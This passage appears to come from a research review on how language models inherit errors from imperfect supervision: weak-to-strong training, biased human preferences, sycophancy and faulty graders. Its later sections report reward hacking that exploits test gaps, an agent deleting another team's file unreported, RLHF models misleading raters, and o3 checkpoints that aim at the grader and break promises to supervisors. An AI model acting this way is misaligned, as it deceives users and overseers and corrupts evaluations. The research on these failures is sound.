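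The team varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable moves. At a temperature of 1, moves are sampled according to the model's own probabilities, and near 0 the most probable move is almost always chosen. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than that of any player in their training data.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't do this at a temperature of 1, provided that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Such a model plays as if it picked a random player to choose each move, so its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, the model instead plays the most common move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are split evenly between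 two blunders. A randomly chosen player finds the best move 40% of the time, but the model plays it every time. If 45% of players make the same blunder and every other move is less common, the model makes that blunder every time.

They also prove that low temperature helps in two idealised cases. In the first, a single player makes the best move except for occasional random ones. In the second, each player in a group plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest, so the vote in a position is decided by whoever plays it perfectly.

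In games played by ChessFormer 1000, the lowest temperature raised the share of moves that matched the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The expected chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, which suggests the vote mostly prevents blunders at critical moments. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so the model must be combining evidence from similar positions.

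ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players' mistakes were too similar. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may lack knowledge that a 2000-rated player has. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This is consistent with the explanation, but three models are too few to confirm it.

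Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the errors directly by simulating experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held an independent false belief about each remaining fact. After training on text by 100 experts, GPT-2, an early language model, answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The number of experts matters because each one keeps repeating their own false beliefs. With five experts, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact (0.8⁵).

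Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, and a majority vote then fails. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Most people may believe some legal myth, but lawyers may write most of the text about that law. For two experts, let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their scores on a question, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the shares of the training text on that question that each one wrote. A model that imitates the mixture can beat both experts only if

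average of (*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*g*₁ − *g*₂) > 0

In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to write more about it.

### Imitating the wrong cause

A model that learns by imitation may link an action to something that accompanies it rather than to its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model may not brake for a pedestrian. A model trained on the same recordings with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

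Both models can see the pedestrian, so this failure doesn't require hidden information. It comes from an extra clue that the demonstrator's own action produced. But hidden information can make a model more likely to rely on such clues. If a driver brakes for several seconds because of a siren that the model can't hear, the best visible sign that the driver will keep braking is that the car is already braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which models that receive a history of recent observations learn to repeat the previous action.

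To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the model's input in simple control tasks and Atari games. Models with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the added input improved the model's predictions of the expert's moves in new recordings but lowered its score when it played.

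They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions in new recordings better than a model without it. But when the models drove, the one given the path covered little more than half the distance the other did and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

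A developer who compares such models only on more recordings will therefore choose the wrong one. To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of the input variables. They then let versions that used different subsets act and compared their scores, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagreed most.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

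If people supervise a model that is more capable than they are, it might learn their mistakes or rely on its own better knowledge. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by replacing the people with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

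They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75%, and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the share of the gap recovered is one half. It would be zero if the student only matched its supervisor.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning.

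| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions but less of it in chess. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, although ordinary fine-tuning trains them to copy the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would recover none of the gap.

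The students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that always gave the correct answer would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, but the real students often agreed noticeably more. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often, even though they have more capacity to fit them.

Burns and colleagues warn that the same may not hold with human supervisors. Their student models may have been bad at reproducing a small model's peculiar mistakes, but a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may predict human mistakes much more easily. The student models' training text also contained many correct answers to questions like those in the experiment, which may have made the task artificially easy.

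Students improved when training also rewarded them for trusting their own predictions. The training target combined the supervisor's label with the student's current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help on every task, and later methods have not completely closed the gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, which *Trust Functions* (2026) describes as persistent.

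### Why equally accurate labels produced different students

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of mistake matters by controlling how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. The task was to judge whether proposed answers to science questions were correct. They turned each question into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model and trained simple linear classifiers on these lists.

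Each supervisor used only the first *k* numbers in a list, while the student used them all. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly, by ignoring the remaining numbers. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of labels:

- **Predictable errors:** the supervisor's own labels. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right.
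- **Random errors:** correct labels, flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A mixture:** the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers, with varying amounts of random flipping on top. The student came close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips.

The student thus removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. An idealised example shows why we can't predict the result from label accuracy alone. Suppose that 70% of the labels are correct in each of three datasets, and the student has enough data to learn the most common label for every recognisable kind of question.

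| How the errors arise | Accuracy of the labels | Student's accuracy | Student's match with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of correct labels flipped at random | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| A fixed rule that is wrong on 30% of questions | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| A fixed rule that is wrong on 20%, then one label in six flipped at random | 70% | 80% | 83% |

Random flips and fixed rules have the same effects here as in the example of the thousand emails, and the mixture combines both effects. In the real test, the student matched predictable labels less than 100% of the time, probably because it had limited data and a mild penalty against extreme settings.

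Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on datasets with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. Depending on the dataset, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions a strong model was least sure about, or the questions it most confidently answered correctly. The results varied widely. Students trained with flipped labels on the longest questions quickly learned to answer long questions wrongly, whereas those trained with random flips often kept improving throughout training.

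In the most extreme version, the team made the supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy by adding to each question a sentence that revealed whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Even with the penalty that rewarded students for relying on their own answers, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. Like the visible sender's address in the mislabelled mailing list example, the added sentence gave the model the feature that predicted the errors.

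Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student. They measure mistakes by their average squared size and divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. With enough data, the best student in this setting has

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

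The student doesn't learn the part of a supervisor's error that it can't represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the science-question test, the student had every number that the supervisor used, so it could represent all the supervisor's mistakes.

A student model's existing weaknesses also matter. *SIMIT* (2026) argues that two sets of labels with the same error rate can have different effects if one set's errors fall on questions the model already gets wrong. Wrong labels on those questions reinforce the model's mistakes, while wrong labels elsewhere conflict with what it has learned.

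### Copied mistakes or hard questions?

In their debate about human raters, Wentworth and Turner disagreed over the results of Burns and colleagues as well as the digit experiments. Turner saw the results as evidence that stronger models increasingly ignore their supervisors' predictable mistakes. Wentworth thought that copied mistakes were still the main thing holding the student models back.

Wentworth read rough figures off the published graphs. On the language questions, a weak supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the student made its own mistakes on 6% of all questions. When the supervisor was wrong, a medium-sized student agreed with it about 70% of the time. Wentworth attributed these shared errors, which make up 28 percentage points of the student's 34% error rate, to copying.

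Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes even if both train on correct labels. A supervisor and student of about the same size gave very similar answers, but the student would have made many of the same mistakes without a supervisor to copy.

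To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare the student with the same large model trained on correct labels, using only the questions that the supervisor got wrong. Suppose the model trained on correct labels gets 40% of these questions wrong. Since the supervisor's errors make up 40% of the test, shared difficulty would account for 16 of Wentworth's 28 points, and the weak labels for the other 12. The graph of agreement with mistakes did not include this comparison.

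By Wentworth's figures, the student is right 66% of the time, 6 points more often than its supervisor. If those 6 points are a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and the same student trained on correct labels, as was typical for the smallest supervisor and largest student, then correct labels would raise the student's accuracy to 84%. The weak labels would therefore account for 18 points of error, about half of the student's total. This estimate is rough because it combines results from students of different sizes.

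Other results from the experiment show that at least some of the copying was real. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. The difficulty of the questions did not change during training, so it can't explain the fall. On language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points. Rewarding students for confidence in their own answers also made them agree less often with the supervisor's mistakes, so they must have been able to answer some of those questions correctly.

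The student can also benefit when each model knows things that the other doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) calls this complementary knowledge and uses it to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. The researchers studied 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same language tasks. Li and Cai cite the work as evidence that a supervisor's value depends on both its accuracy and how well it complements the student.

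### Supervisors with a deliberate bias

In more recent experiments, the supervisor has a known bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses image collections in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the label. In one, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a supervisor trained on these pictures tends to judge a bird by its background.

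The exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, form a minority group. Let *ℓ* be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *u* its share of the pictures that the supervisor labels for the student, and *t* its share of the test. In the team's simplified mathematical model, the extra error caused by the background is proportional to

- (*t* − *ℓ*)² for the supervisor
- (*u* − *ℓ*)² for a student that represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the supervisor

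Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the supervisor's data and half of the test. The student avoids this extra error entirely if the minority also makes up 5% of the student's pictures, but inherits all of it if the minority makes up half of them. A student that represents backgrounds exactly as the supervisor does inherits all of the extra error in both cases.

This result is surprising because balanced data is the usual remedy for this kind of bias. But the supervisor saw few exceptions in training, so it labels them less reliably, and a balanced set contains more of these exceptions. Experiments with four image collections fitted the theory. When the supervisor had trained on biased data, students trained on pictures with the same imbalance beat it on average, and their advantage shrank as the pictures became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, balanced pictures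 were better for the student too.

Liu and colleagues also retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, and penalized confident disagreement with the labels less severely. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. For the supervisors with biased training data, part of the improvement probably came from removing many of the exceptions, which were the pictures those supervisors labelled worst.

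Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) tested slanted demonstrations, although their demonstrator was a stronger model than the learner. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write political texts from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on them. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked the Llama model to argue opposite sides of the same issue, and another model judged whether each pair of responses treated the two sides equally. The share of pairs judged even-handed fell from 82.0% to 49.8% after fine-tuning.

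The training texts leaned in both directions, but opposite slants do not average out as random label flips do. Every target was slanted, so the model had no balanced text to learn from. When Harris and colleagues stated the author's viewpoint in each training prompt and asked for an unbiased text at test time, the share recovered to 64.8%. Stating a random viewpoint had no such effect, so the improvement depended on the model connecting each slant with its description. The judge and the demonstrator came from the same model family, which may have affected the scores.

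In a second experiment, the model checked users' answers to addition problems. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while falsely agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was swayed. If those values were equally likely, both responses earned 1 point on average, so a model without information about the evaluator would not score higher by correcting the user. Ordinary training left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%, about where it had started. When the training prompts described the evaluator and the test prompts described one that could not be swayed, the rate fell to an average of 21.6%. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

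### Repairing the demonstrations

A developer can have a strong model rewrite weak demonstrations before training it on them. In *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) wanted GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate and used a weaker model, Falcon-7B, to write the examples. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman, the correct answer.

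They prove that direct fine-tuning forces a trade-off in a simplified model of this situation. The student picks up the demonstrations' errors if training pulls it strongly towards them, and keeps its old style if the pull is weak. The errors in this model are random, but they don't average out because the student fits the answer to each question separately, from a single demonstration. A student that pooled evidence from similar questions could do better.

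Their alternative is to show the strong model several of the weak demonstrations in its prompt, have it answer other questions in the same way, and then fine-tune it on those answers. GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style from the examples and named Paul Newman. This works if the examples make the intended style clear and the strong model has already learned the facts. If all the examples share a mistake, the strong model may copy it as part of the style.

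A developer can also use comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested this on maths problems, database code and instructions that included unsafe requests. Small language models wrote the demonstrations and judged which of two answers was better, and models with up to 70 billion parameters learned from this supervision.

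The larger models fine-tuned on the flawed demonstrations did better than the small models that wrote them, but much worse than when they were fine-tuned on correct demonstrations. Developers usually follow such fine-tuning with training on comparisons between answers. For this step, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When the comparisons were also unreliable, DPO improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

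DPO penalizes a model for moving too far from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned the mistakes in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. DPO did improve the model, even after flawed demonstrations, when a judge with access to the correct answers made the comparisons.

Iterative label refinement uses the same kind of comparisons to repair the training data:

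1. Fine-tune a model on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write an alternative to each demonstration.
3. Ask the judge which version is better, and keep that one.
4. Fine-tune a new model on the updated data, and repeat.

This method improved on the initial model and beat DPO in all four tested combinations of task and model size. It also did better on general instructions when people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. When supervision was reliable, DPO worked well without the repairs.

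An unreliable judge can still improve the data. Suppose that 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the model's alternatives are correct, and that the two are independent. Both versions are then correct for 20% of the questions, and exactly one is correct for 50%. If the judge picks the correct version in 70% of the cases where only one is correct, the share of correct demonstrations rises from 40% to 55%.

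However, a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the demonstrator can make the demonstrations worse. If the judge prefers the wrong version 70% of the time on some kind of question, the share of correct demonstrations for that kind falls from 40% to 35%. In the experiments with small models, the judge and the demonstrator started from the same pretrained model, so they probably shared some weaknesses. The repairs still helped overall, but average accuracy doesn't show whether accuracy fell on some kinds of question.

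## What do biased human preferences and faulty graders teach?

Developers can use comparisons between answers to repair demonstrations, but more often they use them to train a chatbot directly. A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices by giving every answer a score, and the chatbot then trains to write answers that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns errors in the ratings along with the raters' real preferences, and training the chatbot on its scores can make those errors larger.

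### How a comparison becomes a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank players from the results of their games. It assumes that every answer has a reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

With a difference of 0 the chance is 50%. It is 62% for a difference of 0.5, 73% for 1 and 95% for 3.

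The reward model infers scores from the raters' choices. If raters prefer A to B in a share *q* of comparisons, log loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and the other praises the plan. The accurate answer is better by 0.5 on the reward model's scale, so careful raters would choose it 62% of the time. If a random 20% of their choices are recorded backwards, the accurate answer wins 57% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores it 0.30 higher instead of 0.5, which still ranks it first.

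Now suppose that no record is flipped, but praise adds 1 to an answer's appeal for every rater. The accurate answer is then 0.5 behind, and raters choose it 38% of the time. The reward model learns to rank the answer with praise above the accurate one, and it can favour praise on other questions too, because praise is easy to recognise.

Random flips also shrink large reward differences, which this example doesn't show. At a flip rate of 20%, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so no learned difference can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. A true difference of 4, perhaps between a sound answer and a dangerous one, shrinks to 1.3. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly but underestimates how much worse the dangerous one is.

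### How training on the score magnifies a bias

A chatbot that simply pursued the highest score could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If training reaches the best possible solution, each answer's probability is proportional to

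(its starting probability) × exp(reward/β)

The odds of one answer against another are therefore the starting odds times exp(difference in reward/β). A bias of *b* in favour of one answer multiplies its odds by exp(*b*/β), in addition to the effect of the answer's real merits. With *b* = 1, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 150 at β = 0.2, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The table applies this to the business plan. The starting model chooses between the two answers and praises the plan 10% of the time.

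| Penalty strength β | Praise after training, perfect ratings | Praise after training, 20% random flips | Praise after training, bias of 1 towards praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 5.8% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 94% |

As β falls and the chatbot is optimized harder for the score, random flips do less and less damage while the bias does more. The raters chose praise 62% of the time, so a model that only imitated them would praise the plan at that rate. At β = 0.1, the trained chatbot praises it 94% of the time.

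Whether a biased reward makes a chatbot more agreeable overall depends on the answers it already tends to write. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise a formal analysis of this by Shapira and colleagues. The direction of change depends on the covariance, across the starting model's own answers, between agreeing with the user and getting a high reward. With a simple yes-or-no measure of agreement, training increases agreement, at least at first, if the answers that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't. A bias towards agreement may therefore have no visible effect on questions where the agreeing answers are much worse in other ways.

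The same sort of problem can arise without biased ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite work by Gao and colleagues, who found that training hard against any imperfect reward model can eventually lower the real quality of the answers while the reward model's score keeps rising. Methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model, can show the same decline in quality.

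### What an audit of preference data found

Errors in real preference data seem to be common. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two chatbot answers. For each pair, they scored both answers with eight of the best reward models then available and counted how many models agreed with the person's choice.

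| Reward models that agree with the human choice | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Fewer than half of the reward models agreed with the human choice in just over a quarter of the pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so Yeh and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 160 of the pairs. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices.

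Some of the original labels were wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, an answer that proposed asking the dog was labelled as better than one that suggested a bed and toys. Of the pairs where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to simple mistakes like this one. Such mistakes are probably close to random. If so, they mostly shrink the gaps between scores.

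The three annotators disagreed with one another mostly because they applied different thresholds for calling an answer good (37% of the causes), weighed different criteria (29%), or faced a question of taste, such as where to go on holiday (28%). If most raters put politeness above completeness, the reward model will learn the same preference.

Forcing annotators to choose between two answers causes another problem, especially in the harmlessness data, where they often called both answers bad. The Bradley–Terry model learns only from differences between answers, so a choice between two harmful ones can't lower both scores, and it can teach the model to reward the better-written one.

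Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data automatically and trained a Llama model on it. In their best comparison, GPT-4 judged 77% of this model's answers to be at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. But the eight reward models were also trained on preference data, and if they overrate flattery as the raters do, the audit will miss flattering answers that won unfairly.

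### Could a rater's state of mind bias the data?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could lead raters to make the same errors, largely regardless of who the raters are. People paid to rate chatbot answers may also have to review violent or abusive material, sometimes for the same contractor. The strain could change which answers they prefer, for instance by making intense emotional reassurance more attractive than measured advice. If many raters work under these conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

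In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the reward *r*(*x*, *y* | *s*) of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* depends on the rater's state *s*, and the reward model learns from the resulting probabilities averaged over all states. States that vary independently around a stable preference act like additional label noise, but if one state is common for a long time, collecting more ratings does not remove its influence.

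Which answer the reward model ranks first depends on how common strain is among the raters. If strain adds 2 to the appeal of the reassuring answer in the business plan example, strained raters choose the accurate answer 18% of the time, while other raters choose it 62% of the time. When a quarter of the ratings come from strained raters, the accurate answer still wins 51% of the comparisons. When a third do, it wins 48%, and the reward model ranks the reassuring answer first.

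The reward model never sees the rater's state, but it can still learn the preference because it sees which answers contain emotional reassurance.

So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five testable predictions and describe an audit and a pilot study, but have not reported results from either. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators is about content moderators rather than people who rank chatbot answers. The idea is also hard for outsiders to check because developers seldom release records of what a rater had seen earlier in the day.

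### Flattery in released models

The evidence for a bias towards agreement is much better. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what users say or believe at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing preference data. Answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount. Perez and colleagues had earlier found in tests that sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

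Sycophancy remained common in later systems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair it.

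In the 2025 preprint of that study, by Cheng and colleagues, participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher. If a developer trains a model on ratings like these, the problem is the same as in the business-plan example, where raters sincerely prefer the worse answer. The comparison with people doesn't show how much of the models' sycophancy came from such ratings, since the models could also have learned some of it from other training data.

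OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is closer to a direct demonstration. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

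The warning signs before the release were informal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users tried the new version. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model on the strength of the good results. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because its users had much the same taste as the users whose ratings had trained the model. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem.

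Raters can also reward wrong answers because they miss the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly solved programming problems or answered questions about long texts. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, but convincing wrong answers scored as well as right ones and were sometimes easier to produce.

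### A human distortion that improved training

Some consistent distortions in human judgment may be useful to developers who model them on purpose. People tend to overestimate the chances of rare, extreme outcomes and underestimate the chances of common ones, which behavioural economists call probability weighting. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* describes work by Sijia Liu, Niklas Muennighoff and Kawin Ethayarajh, who built this pattern into the training step that follows pretraining.

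A model trained offline learns from a fixed set of rated answers, while a model trained online keeps writing new answers and receiving new scores. Online training is slow and expensive, but it produced results 30–60% better in experiments by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh. The usual explanation is that fresh answers are better training material. The researchers argue that online training also happens to weight outputs in roughly the way people weight probabilities.

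The humanline method makes two changes to offline training. It regularly updates the reference model that the trained model is penalised for moving away from, and it sets different limits on how far the model may raise and lower a probability in one step. On instruction-following tasks, answers from a model trained with ordinary offline training beat GPT-4 Turbo's about 15% of the time, compared with about 25% for both humanline and online training. On a set of 500 maths problems, humanline and online training both scored about 59%, although humanline collected new training material 64 times less often.

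The three researchers describe this match as an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold, and their psychological explanation is only one of several possible ones. The match also concerns probability weighting, which changes how strongly each output counts in training, whereas a taste for praise changes which answer counts as better. So the success of humanline is no reason to leave a taste for praise in the ratings.

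### When the grader is a program

Automatic graders for mathematics and programming are not affected by fatigue or flattery, but they do have bugs and gaps.

Random errors in a grader do little lasting harm. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of attempts. Correct solutions then earn 0.8 points on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the advantage of being correct falls from 1 point to 0.6. According to the formula for the trained model, with β = 0.1, training still raises its accuracy from 30% to 99.4%, provided it is capable of solving the problems. Progress will be slower, because each attempt carries less information.

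Suppose a grader's only fault is that it runs each program on a few fixed inputs, so a program that merely lists the expected outputs always passes. The model cheats this way in 1% of its attempts, and its honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. Cheating earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. If the honest success rate can't improve, perhaps because the problems are too hard, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of exp(0.7/0.1), or about 1,100, and the share of attempts that cheat rises from 1% to 92%.

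Before training, the faulty grader was right about 99% of attempts, and the randomly failing one was right about 80%. A developer who picked the more accurate grader would have picked the one that teaches the model to cheat. The fault has little effect on easy problems. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, cheating rises only from 1% to 1.6%.

Wrong answer keys fall between these cases. Nothing in a maths question indicates whether its key contains a misprint, so the errors are random across questions. But every attempt at a question with a misprinted key is graded against the same wrong answer, and a model that trains on the question often enough can memorise that answer.

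Experiments on faulty grading can mislead, because a model's score can rise even when the grades are useless. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct and faulty grades. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct grades, by 24.1 with rewards for answers that matched a wrong solution, and by 21.4 with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same bad grades. The most likely explanation is that training brought out methods Qwen had already learned, so its improvement isn't evidence that systematic grading errors are harmless.

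Exploiting a fault in the grader is called reward hacking. Faisal (2026) gives an example in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In a safety test, an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, point out that most known cases were discovered only after the fact, in large commercial systems that outsiders can't study under controlled conditions. They rebuilt classic safety puzzles as text games for language models and found that agents could earn high rewards while failing the designers' intended goals.

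### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn to exploit one fault, such as fixed test inputs, without any notion of a grader. It might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Such a model could exploit faults that never came up in its training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for it in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning.

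Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Reading the model's written reasoning helps a little. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Telling the model openly what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, since a capable model may suspect a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 suspected a trap and wrote the code the user would prefer.

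Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, the list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. Neither copy was told anything about these preferences in the test itself. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader likes them) − (rate of comprehensions if the grader dislikes them)

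It matters that the articles also mention an opposing authority. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might write comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or because its training data had just discussed them so much.

During o3's training, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow across 14 coding tests, though by varying amounts. The gap changed comparatively little when the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

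The team then gave the model a reason to lie. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Articles say the grader rewards finishing the task | Articles say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

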